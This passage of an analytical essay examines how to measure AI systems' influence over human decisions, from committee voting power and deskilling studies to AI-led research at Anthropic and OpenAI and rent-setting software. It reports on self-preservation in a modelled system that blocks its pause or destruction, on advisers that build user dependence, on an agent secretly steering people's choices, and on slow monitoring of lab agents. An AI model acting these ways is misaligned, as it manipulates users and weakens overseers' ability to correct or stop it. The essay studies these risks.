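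That is slightly more than the 75 points the system gets from two members who always obey it. Majority voting amplifies a mild influence that affects everyone, because independent opinions tend to cancel out while the system's influence pushes in one direction. Yet every member could truthfully say they had often voted against the recommendation, and a list of decisive coalitions would contain only people. An analyst therefore needs to measure each member's deference before calculating the committee's. The analyst also needs to check whether members depart from the advice on the same projects, because the 79-point figure assumes they do so independently.

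### Seeing who decided

Minutes rarely record why people voted as they did, so, like the benefits office's logs, they can't show whether members deferred or agreed. Committees that decide by consensus may leave no votes to analyse.

Outsiders may also be wrong about who took part. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) recounts how litigation revealed that two American officials had used ChatGPT to classify the grants that the government then cancelled. Someone working from the funding agency's organisation chart would have left the chatbot, and perhaps the two officials, out of the decisive coalition.

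The same difficulty affects Moon and Boudreaux's recommendation that policymakers consider minimum requirements for human presence in decisive coalitions, at least for high-stakes matters such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. If the rule is that every decisive coalition must include a person, the committee satisfies it when Dina and Emil defer, because the system still needs at least one independent member to win. Yet the system then has half the voting power. If Chen starts deferring too, the system alone decides, but a regulator who looked only at the seats would find nothing wrong, because the formal coalition of Chen, Dina and Emil consists entirely of people.

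A better threshold would count only members who have been shown to vote against the system sometimes, and require that they can carry a decision without it. With two members deferring, the committee would meet this threshold, though Asha, Bruno and Chen would all have to agree to carry a decision. With three deferring, the committee would fail to meet it.

### Agency audits

Moon and Boudreaux recommend testing whether AI systems reduce the number of people in decisive coalitions, influence outcomes, or shape which options reach people. They also want organisations to check whether they could restore human decision-making. In the June 2026 interview, Boudreaux said the researchers were developing "agency audits" that governments, companies and researchers could use to assess how each new model might affect human decision-making. No results seem to have appeared by early October 2026.

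*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) uses AI-assisted methods to evaluate how well AI assistants support human agency. It is useful for choosing an assistant, but it doesn't measure power in groups, which also depends on how many members defer to the assistant. On a five-member committee that decides by majority vote, the same assistant has a fifth of the voting power if one member defers to it and all of it if three do.

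An agency audit would therefore have to examine the institution as well as the model. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the system's authority is, and paying most attention to trends. On the city committee, these indicators could all stay the same while the system changed the order of the votes, so an auditor would also need the full list of bids and the timetables the system could have chosen.

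## Measuring what people can still secure and take back

Displacement and voting power measure how far an AI system influences decisions. Neither measures what people could still achieve if they wanted something the system doesn't provide, or if someone switched it off. That requires a measure of "power to", and most available measures of it count the outcomes a person can bring about.

### Counting reachable outcomes

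In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a person's actions as the input and the resulting state of the world as the output. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information, in bits, that the person's actions can carry about what happens next. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has 3 bits of empowerment, because 2³ is 8. If an AI system leaves her only four, she has 2 bits.

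Unreliable options count for less. Two buttons that always work give a person 1 bit. If each button produces the other's result 10 per cent of the time, she has about 0.53 bits. If this happens half the time, she has 0 bits. Both results still occur, but they no longer depend on which button she presses.

Empowerment is convenient to measure because an analyst can calculate it without knowing what anyone wants. But for the same reason, a choice among eight shades of grey paint counts as much as a choice among eight careers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* objects that a loss in bits doesn't show what people can still attain, judged by their own values.

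Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) brought goals into the calculation with a measure called POWER, which is roughly how well someone could do on average, over a range of goals, if she pursued each one as well as possible. Suppose a goal gives each outcome a random value between 0 and 1. The best of eight outcomes is then worth about 0.89 on average, and the best of four is worth 0.80, so losing half the options lowers the average by 0.09. They used the measure to prove that, for most goals in such a range, the best strategy favours states that keep more options open. Many researchers cite this as a formal reason to expect AI systems to seek power.

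The philosophers David Thorstad and Christian Tarsney have criticised the argument for relying on the assumed spread of goals, and the criticism applies to measurement too. People lose almost nothing if they nearly always want one of the four outcomes that remain, and almost everything if they nearly always want one of the four that have gone. The figure of 0.09 assumes that they are equally likely to want any of the eight. POWER also does not distinguish luck from control, since a person who gets large rewards whatever she does will have a high score.

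### Counting goals

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could achieve if she had them. For each possible goal *g*, they estimate the probability *V*(*g*) that she would succeed. Her power in bits is

power = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)^ζ

where the sum covers all the goals on the list, and ζ, usually 2, sets how heavily the measure penalises unreliability. Someone who can achieve any of eight goals for certain has 3 bits, as before. If she would succeed only half the time at whichever goal she chose, the sum is 8 × 0.25, or 2, and she has 1 bit.

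The estimates of *V*(*g*) come from a model of how people behave, including their mistakes, habits and expectations of one another. This is the main advance on empowerment, which ignores human error. Suppose someone picks the option she wants 60 per cent of the time from a menu of six, but only 28 per cent from a menu of twenty. On this measure she has about 1.1 bits of power with the short menu and 0.65 with the long one, so an AI system that added the fourteen extra options would reduce her power.

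Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, extend the measure. They derive the formula from stated requirements instead of simply choosing it. For example, adding an impossible goal to the list must not change anyone's power, and a person's power in two unrelated areas of life must add up. They also discount goals that take longer to reach, and they combine the power *I* of different people into one total:

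*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ*I*)

The parameter ξ sets how much weight the total gives to people with the least power. If two people have 3 bits each and ξ is 1, *P* is 2. If an AI system then raises one of them to 5 bits and reduces the other to 1, *P* falls to 0.91, whereas an ordinary average would stay at 3 and not show the second person's loss. While that person has only 1 bit, giving the other more power cannot raise *P* above 1.

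Heitzig and Potham designed the measure as an objective for AI systems to pursue, and an auditor who uses it has to decide which goals to list. Replacing "get a job" with "become a nurse" and "become a driver" can raise someone's score without changing her life. The absolute number of bits therefore means little, but an auditor can compare scores before and after a system arrives if the list and the model of behaviour stay the same. Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient choice of goals could lead to wishful thinking.

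### Losses to people the system isn't serving

An AI system can increase one person's power while reducing someone else's. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured this in simulations on a five-by-five grid. A simulated user and bystander each moved towards a goal square and got a new goal on arrival. Walls and movable boxes could block their way. An AI assistant learned to help the user, either by increasing the user's empowerment or by inferring the user's goal and clearing the path. Its training took no account of the bystander's interests.

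The researchers then estimated how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. They counted the bystander as disempowered if it had less influence with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random in the same layout. They tested each of four kinds of assistant on 100 random layouts.

| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a loss, when it increased the user's empowerment | Layouts with a loss, when it inferred the user's goal |
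|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These figures are shares of layouts and don't measure how much influence the bystander lost. If any loss counts, an assistant that helped bystanders as often as it harmed them would score around 50 per cent, so most of the figures are less alarming than they look. The exception is the 96 per cent for the assistant that inferred goals, which repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user, apparently because those movements got in the way. With the same abilities but the other objective, the rate was 27 per cent, so the loss depended heavily on what the developers had trained the assistant to do.

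Some losses came from inaction. In one layout, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user. A log of the assistant's actions would not record this loss.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to increase the sum of both parties' empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals. The results show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without malice, though a small grid can't show how often this happens in offices or hospitals. The bystanders couldn't complain, adapt or retaliate, as real ones might.

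### What people can secure if the system does its worst

Heitzig and Potham's measure counts every goal a person can achieve with an AI system's help, even if she could achieve none of them once the system stopped helping.

Adam Oberman's *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes a stricter measure. It defines a person's guaranteed power as the best result she can secure through her own choices, whatever messages the adviser sends. To calculate it, one finds the result of each strategy she could adopt when the adviser sends the messages most damaging to that strategy, then takes the best of those results.

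Suppose a benefits officer can either approve or refuse a claim. If she wants to approve it and the system advises refusal, she secures her choice in a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is the compliance weight. The benefits office's ε on advice to refuse was 0.875, so she secures her choice in 12.5 per cent of these cases.

If the system always recommended what she wanted, she would get it every time, but her guaranteed power would still be 12.5 per cent, because guaranteed power measures what she could get even if the system recommended against it. Oberman acknowledges that this is Pettit's idea of domination in numerical form.

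An officer would probably follow terrible advice less often, so the 12.5 per cent isn't a forecast. Someone who learns from the advice can also secure at least as much as someone who only obeys or ignores it.

Small amounts of influence can still cause large losses when decisions build on one another, because one bad decision may leave a person worse off at every later step. In one of Oberman's examples, a person cares about roughly the next ten rounds and follows the adviser 5 per cent of the time. Under the general bound, a hostile adviser could make her lose at most half of everything she could have gained. In most situations the loss would be much smaller.

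### How reliance grows

A measurement of ε when a system arrives may soon be out of date, because people who use a system often come to rely on it more. Oberman models the change from one round to the next as

next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the system's messages build reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Suppose a person starts with an ε of 0.20, η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. After one round, ε is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80, or 0.27. After ten rounds it is about 0.57. It eventually settles at η ÷ (η + δ), or about 0.67, where the growth and fading of reliance balance. As ε rises to that level, the share of choices she can guarantee falls from 80 per cent to about 33 per cent.

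Displacement might not reveal any of this. A message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person was going to do anyway. For example, a navigation app might confirm a driver's familiar route every morning. The advice changes no decisions, so displacement is zero, but the driver gradually stops checking it. An auditor therefore has to measure ε repeatedly, using test cases where the person and the system would disagree.

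To examine whether a system would have any reason to encourage reliance, Oberman considers an adviser trained to maximise the user's approval. He assumes that people rate the same answer more highly when they rely on the adviser. In each round the adviser can give the most useful answer, or a slightly less useful one that builds dependence. With his numbers, the less useful answer immediately lowers approval by 0.1. If ε starts at zero, that answer also raises approval by 0.01 in every later round, and each later round counts for 5 per cent less than the one before.

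Fourteen later rounds are worth about 0.097, which is less than the adviser loses by building dependence, while fifteen are worth about 0.102, which is more. The adviser therefore does best by never building dependence in sessions of fifteen rounds, but building it in sessions of sixteen. Different numbers would move this threshold, so it doesn't establish a safe length for a conversation. But it shows why a system might appear fine in a short trial and still encourage dependence over a longer relationship.

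Wiping the system's memory before each session can remove the incentive if it also returns the person's reliance to zero. A limit on ε imposed from outside would protect part of her guaranteed power. Neither measure would undo harm that bad advice had already caused. It is also unclear who could enforce such a limit in a society where the enforcers use AI systems too.

The model is theoretical, and nobody has estimated η and δ for a real AI system. A single ε also can't describe someone who trusts a system on tax but not on medicine. The model leaves out changes in what people want and assumes their unaided ability stays constant. But people may get worse at a job they have stopped doing, and neither the memory wipe nor the limit on ε would prevent that.

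### Testing whether people can take the work back

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making, which takes more than a written policy. The benefits office would need to establish who may switch its system off, how long the office could keep deciding claims without it, and whether its officers can still decide them well.

An auditor should look for a named person who can stop the system today without anyone else's consent. An officer can reject one recommendation, but perhaps only the director can suspend the system, and the contract may require her to give the supplier three months' notice. The simplest test is to ask her to suspend it for a day. If she refuses because the disruption would be too great, the auditor has evidence that the office depends on the system, without having to switch it off.

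A theoretical result from Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggests that an AI system's off-switch becomes harder to use as the system becomes more helpful. They consider a system that tries to maximise human power and can disable its own controls. In most versions of the example, it lets people pause it but stops them from destroying it, because they would otherwise lose its help permanently. It may also block the pause button if people would lose too much power while it was paused. Human managers could easily reason the same way. Heitzig and Potham suggest making such a system assume that it might malfunction, which would give it a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

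The second test compares how long the office can work without the system with how long it would need to replace it. Suppose ten officers decide 1,000 claims a week with the system and could decide 400 without it. With the system off, the backlog would grow by 600 claims a week. If the office can tolerate a backlog of 1,800, it can work this way for three weeks. If it would need six months to hire and train enough officers, it can't take the work back, even though the director could switch the system off this afternoon. With 25 officers, the office could decide all 1,000 claims a week without the system and continue indefinitely.

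The key comparison is between how long an institution can cope and how long it needs to recover. Recovery can become impractical well before RAND's formal end state, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything. A one-day drill won't reveal whether recovery is still practical, because staff can postpone difficult cases and work late for a day.

The office could test whether officers can still do the job by giving them claims with known answers, without the system's advice, and comparing their accuracy with results from the same test before the system arrived. Offices that never ran the earlier test can't tell whether officers who do badly have lost the skill or never had it. Hospitals often have better records, and some of the most useful evidence comes from doctors who look for growths in the bowel.

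### Evidence on loss of skill

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that may become cancerous).

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, which introduced AI software in late 2021 and afterwards switched it on or off depending on the date. It compares colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of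 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This result is worrying because all the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between autumn and winter. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, mentions time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The patients in the later period were slightly younger, which would tend to lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, though they didn't know why doctors had referred over a third of the patients.

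Other measures in the study were less clear. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a difference that chance could explain, and the number of advanced adenomas barely changed. The doctors were also still using AI on other days, so the study can't show whether they would have recovered if the AI had been removed permanently.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing reversibility in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI software, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. They measured the share of examinations that found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

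| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more while they had the software. After adjusting for differences between individual doctors, the researchers found that neither group differed significantly from its starting level once the software was removed. They therefore saw neither lasting learning nor loss of skill.

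That doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3 per cent to about 23, which is not much smaller than the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed. The software didn't help the experienced Norwegian doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to depend on it, which could explain why the Norwegian and Polish results differ. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a further study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result a reassuring signal. On this evidence, loss of skill among experienced doctors is a real possibility, but nobody has yet established it.

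Even if the Polish result is right, patients may be better off with the software. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A hospital could therefore find more adenomas with the software while its doctors became less able to find them alone. A measure of patients' health would show the gain but not the doctors' dependence on the software, which would matter only if the software failed or the hospital wanted to stop using it.

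### A modelled point of no return

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes much further than the medical studies. In it, Park, Kim and Han (2026) present a mathematical model in which human skill collapses suddenly once AI becomes good enough. Skill *H* and the share of work that people delegate *D* both run from 0 to 1, and skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning, which requires practice on work that people haven't delegated. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. People delegate more when the AI system's ability, *K*, exceeds their own, and when others are delegating too.

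In simulations, average skill stays above 0.80 as long as *K* is below 0.80. It falls to about 0.59 when *K* is 0.85 and to 0.16 when *K* is 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, and it stays between 0.82 and 0.92 when they vary their assumptions. Past the threshold, recovery is extremely slow even if people stop using AI.

That slowness comes from the equation, which makes learning proportional to existing skill plus 0.01, so people with almost no skill learn almost nothing however much they practise. The assumption might suit a profession whose last expert has retired, but it seems wrong for one that still has teachers and textbooks. Medical students, for example, start with no skill at colonoscopy and learn it within a few years.

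The evidence for the threshold is thin. Park and colleagues chose the rate of forgetting for colonoscopy that reproduces the Polish fall, so the match can't count as a test. They did the same with an experiment in which students who had used GPT-4 freely scored 17 per cent lower in exams without it. For airline pilots, they treated the share who failed a test as the share of skill pilots had lost. Their broadest test fits the mathematics scores of 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, but it uses internet access to represent delegation, and most of that period came before chatbots.

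It is also hard to place a real system on the scale. Park and colleagues divide AI systems' scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts, which gives GPT-4 an average of 0.86 in March 2023. By that measure, the world passed the model's threshold of 0.85 more than three years ago. Since the model describes where skill eventually settles, the absence of a collapse so far doesn't refute it. But exam scores are a poor guide to how much of a job people will hand over, and regulators shouldn't treat 0.85 as a measured limit, because it is a property of the model.

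The model's more useful result is its prediction that people would keep much more of their skill if they had to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI. The students' experiment gives the general idea some support, because a version of GPT-4 that offered hints instead of answers didn't lower their scores. In the Polish study, however, 47 per cent of the examinations analysed after AI arrived took place without it, and the detection rate still fell. One case in five may not be enough practice if AI caused that fall, and if it didn't, the model's rate of forgetting for colonoscopy has no basis.

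The benefits office could measure how well its officers decide alone by withholding the AI's advice on a random fifth of claims each month. This would also give the officers regular practice and provide the missing baseline for measuring displacement.

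## Applying the measures to economic decisions

No one has a good estimate of the share of consequential economic decisions that AI systems settle. The figures people usually quote describe how much work the systems do. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of businesses' uses of its model Claude through its programming interface involved automation, in which the customer hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. On its Claude.ai website the figure was about 50 per cent. A company that has Claude copy 10,000 invoices into a spreadsheet adds heavily to the automated share without handing over any decisions. If its director discusses with Claude which of two factories to close and takes its advice, that probably counts as only one non-automated use.

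### The work, the method and the goal

An AI system can take over the work without choosing the method, or choose the method without choosing the goal. At the packaging manufacturer, the work is placing orders, the method is choosing the supplier and when to buy, and the goal is keeping the factory stocked at the lowest cost.

*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis et al., 2026) describes how responsibility in supply chains shifts from people to agents as the agents become more autonomous. The agent first takes over carrying out tasks, then forming them, then breaking the goal into smaller goals, and finally interpreting the goal. In this account, people own the goal throughout.

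By the last step, the manager may own the goal but have little control over what it means in practice. The goal of "the lowest cost" doesn't specify how much the purchasing agent should pay to avoid running out of boxes during a strike. If the agent decides that avoiding this risk isn't worth the money, it has settled part of the goal, even though the manager wrote the instruction and its wording never changed.

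Trumpler and colleagues also distinguish the decisions an agent is permitted to make (its authority) from how independently it makes them (its autonomy). They tested their autonomy score in a simulation of the beer distribution game, a standard exercise in which firms along a supply chain order stock from one another. The score was only weakly related to costs. Greater autonomy helped the firms furthest from the customer and harmed those nearest. Though only a simulation, this suggests that a company can't tell from its costs how much its agents are deciding.

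### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

AI research is the best-documented case, because the companies that build the most capable models have begun to publish figures on how they use those models to build the next ones. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). *AI is now building AI* (Raj) and *AI's role in building AI surging?* (Mint) report the results. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives fuller definitions of the two levels that matter most here.

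| Level | What the AI system does | What people do | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | Finds the problem, works out what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution | Nothing | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervise, correct its course and approve the result | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large pieces of the task | Direct it closely, make the decisions and fit the pieces together | About 64% or more |
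| AL0 to AL2 | Less, or nothing | Most or all of the task | Under 10% |

(Anthropic reported that the share at AL3 or above was more than 90 per cent. Subtracting the 26 per cent above AL3 gives the share at AL3 alone.) In February 2026 the share that Claude led was below 1 per cent.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories within a larger hierarchy. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks and how much AI was involved, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

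Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and these models could err in either direction. For example, they might credit Claude with an idea that a researcher suggested in conversation and never wrote down. Using a second Claude model doesn't remove the problem, because both may misread the records in the same way. An outside team could check their ratings by rating a few hundred of the tasks by hand.

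Surveying staff has problems too, and work records are probably a better starting point. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier risk report in which Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the small sample, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's own earlier research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

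The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent in the share at AL4 also doesn't show how large the underlying change was, because the index counts work above a threshold. Suppose researchers gave Claude close direction on a quarter of all tasks in February, and by August had loosened it just enough for a rater to call it supervision. The share that Claude led would go from nothing to 25 per cent, even if they had loosened it only slightly.

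A bigger problem is that readers can misunderstand "leads". In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes more than a quarter of the work as "driven by" Claude, which could easily suggest that Claude chooses where the research goes. By definition, a person makes the initial request at AL4 and approves the result. Pistillo and colleagues go further in their summary, taking the 26 per cent to mean that the company is increasingly handing over high-level decisions, such as whether a model is safe to deploy. But later in the report they write that people still set the higher-level direction and control the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. The index supports the later passage. It is good evidence that Claude does much of the work and chooses many of the methods, but very little evidence about who sets the goals.

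### OpenAI's figures on human intervention

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

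OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge which of its agents' tasks had succeeded, and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Among the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's figure and Anthropic's 26 per cent don't show which company has gone further, because they measure different things. If a researcher corrects Claude's course halfway through a task, OpenAI's measure would count that as an intervention, but Anthropic could still record the task as one that Claude led. OpenAI's figure also covers only successful tasks, and it counts fixing a file path the same as throwing out the agent's whole approach. To tell whether the agent or the researchers were choosing the method, an analyst would need to know how often the interventions replaced the agent's approach and how often they only fixed details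 such as file paths.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is limited reassurance, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. The instruction "Drop the memory project and work on longer training runs" is ten words, but carrying it out might take a million lines of code and logs. An agent could choose every research direction in the company and planning would still be a tiny share of what it wrote.

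The speed of research also doesn't measure who directs it, since a laboratory could double its speed whether its researchers choose all of the goals or none of them. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR later reviewed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted parts of the analysis. In a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check.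 He also reports METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

### Measuring who sets the direction

Pistillo and colleagues call the gradual delegation of AI research to AI agents "handoff", and divide it into doing the work, reviewing the work, and making decisions. They divide decisions into direction-setting (choosing which questions to investigate and which experiments to run) and authorisation (approving steps where a mistake would be severe or hard to reverse, such as an expensive training run).

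They cite a recent Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed only the overall direction. By their definition, the agents were already doing part of the direction-setting. In the terms used above, the agents did the work and chose the method, while people still set the goal.

One of two proposed measures of direction-setting is the automation level of each category of task, with a flag for any line of research in which AI leads every task. The flag is necessary because an overall share can hide such lines. Suppose two laboratories each have 50 lines of research of equal size. In the first, AI leads 26 per cent of the tasks in every line. In the second, AI leads every task in 13 lines and none in the other 37. Both laboratories would report 26 per cent, but in the first, people are still closely involved in most steps of every project. In the second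 laboratory's 13 AI-led lines, an agent's mistake could pass from the choice of experiment to the analysis and on to the next experiment without a person doing any of the steps in between.

Pistillo and colleagues call such a line "effectively automated". That seems slightly too strong, since at AL4 a person is still supposed to approve the results. The line is automated in practice only if those approvals aren't a real check on the results.

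The other measure is the resources agents can use without asking permission, especially computing power for experiments. An agent that can only propose an experiment has much less "power to" than one that can run it. The measure also has to cover groups of agents that can coordinate. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. If each were allowed ten chip-hours (an invented figure), together they could use 300,000 chip-hours on a single project.

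For authorisation, Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for people, disclose any that an agent made anyway, and test the people who approve them with deliberately flawed proposals. The tests matter most, because an assistant can have a lot of influence over the people who formally make a decision. In a trial the paper cites, an AI agent was secretly assigned to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. If there were two options and the researchers picked the favoured one at random, people would have chosen it half the time without the agent's influence, so displacement would be 36 points and the compliance weight 0.72.

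Their figures on review need more caution. They write in the summary that people review less than 0.01 per cent of agents' activity. Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and passes about 50 to human reviewers, which is at most about one transcript in a million. But this calculation counts only safety reviewers. Researchers also read what their own agents produce, so it doesn't show that the remaining transcripts go unread.

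The speed of review may be more informative. In one incident, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started looking at it three minutes later, but the company didn't stop the run until 2.5 hours later. Pistillo and colleagues would track the whole delay, partly because it should lengthen when reviewers can't keep up. In their example, 5,000 flags from one incident would take about two years to clear at 50 a week, though they acknowledge that reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency.

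Companies have a strong reason to remove these delays. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude spends about 80 per cent of its working sessions waiting for human input. Without that waiting, the same sessions could in principle finish in a fifth of the time.

### How long agents work alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approved fewer steps in advance but interrupted more often. It also measured how long the company's programming agent worked in each turn before stopping. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

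Those long turns show that some users were willing to leave an agent alone for most of an hour, but not how much it decided in that time, since it might have spent 40 minutes waiting for a test to run. A faster model could also make the same decisions in less time, which would lower the measure without changing the agent's influence.

The attention available for each agent may be a better guide. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 working days of agent effort for every human working day in mid-August 2026 and 5.7 by November. A researcher who spent the whole day supervising could give each agent-workday about two and a half hours in August and 84 minutes in November. The real figures must be lower, since researchers also do other work. This doesn't prove that supervision got worse, because better agents may need less of it, but having less time per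 agent-workday limits how closely anyone can check the work.

AI research may also be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. Anthropic concedes that its engineers are in a privileged position, with early access to new tools and relatively stable jobs. Most people affected by an AI system's economic decisions didn't build the system and have no say in how a company uses it.

### Rents recommended by software

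Many large landlords in the United States use software from RealPage that recommends a rent for each flat. In August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and leases, and that the software used the pooled information to recommend rents to all of them.

A landlord's staff could reject any rent that RealPage's software recommended. Former RealPage employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90 per cent of the recommendations. That figure was the top of a range given in interviews, not an audited average, and RealPage has maintained that landlords reject its recommendations far more often than it implies.

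Settling the dispute would be of limited help, because a manager can follow a recommendation partway. Suppose she would have asked $1,900 for a flat, the software recommends $2,000, and she asks $1,980. A log of accepted recommendations would record a rejection, but the advice moved her $80 of the $100 towards the recommended rent, a weight of 0.8. A landlord's log could show only rejections like this one even though the software determined most of the change in its rents.

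The right baseline depends on the question. To measure how much power the software has over rents, an analyst should compare them with what landlords would have charged without it. The lawsuit was only about the use of competitors' private information, so the relevant comparison there is with what landlords would have charged using the same software with only public information. Rents could be much higher than they would be without the software but barely higher than they would be with the public-data version, or the reverse.

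The usual trial would also be misleading here. If RealPage hid its recommendations from the manager of one building, she would still see what neighbouring buildings were charging, and their managers would still be following the software. Her rents might barely change. An analyst could conclude that the recommendations had little effect when they had raised rents across the whole city. To avoid this, a trial would have to withhold recommendations from entire cities, which would be expensive and would leave few cities to compare. Tenants face a similar problem, since they can escape a high rent only if another landlord charges less.

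In November 2025 the Justice Department proposed a settlement in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement bars the software from using competitors' private information to calculate rents, and lets RealPage train its models on such information only if it is at least 12 months old. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing landlords' rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

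The settlement changes what goes into the software's recommendations but leaves the division of labour between manager and software much as it was. Landlords can still accept every recommendation, so the acceptance rate could stay the same even if the settlement did exactly what the Justice Department wanted. Landlords' goal was more revenue before they had the software, and presumably still is. They had handed over much of the method for pursuing that goal, and this became a matter for the courts because their competitors had allegedly handed theirs to the same company.

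### Labour share, AI's share of GDP and unsupervised spending

This kind of company-level evidence exists for only a few industries, but three of the indicators listed by Kulveit and colleagues would cover the whole economy.

Labour's share of GDP is the easiest measure to get, since statistical offices already publish it. A large and lasting fall would show that production had come to depend less on paying people, which is the first step in the argument that people will lose their implicit influence over institutions. But some official US measures started to fall around 2000, long before today's AI systems existed, and economists have blamed trade, the growing market power of large firms, and the way statisticians count the income of the self-employed. Attributing a fall to AI would therefore require comparing industries that adopted AI early with similar ones that didn't.

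A steady labour share would be just as hard to interpret, because the indicator measures pay, and people can be paid just to sign off on decisions. If the manufacturer kept all its buyers on full pay and they approved whatever the purchasing agent proposed, wages would stay the same while the agent gained most of the real authority.

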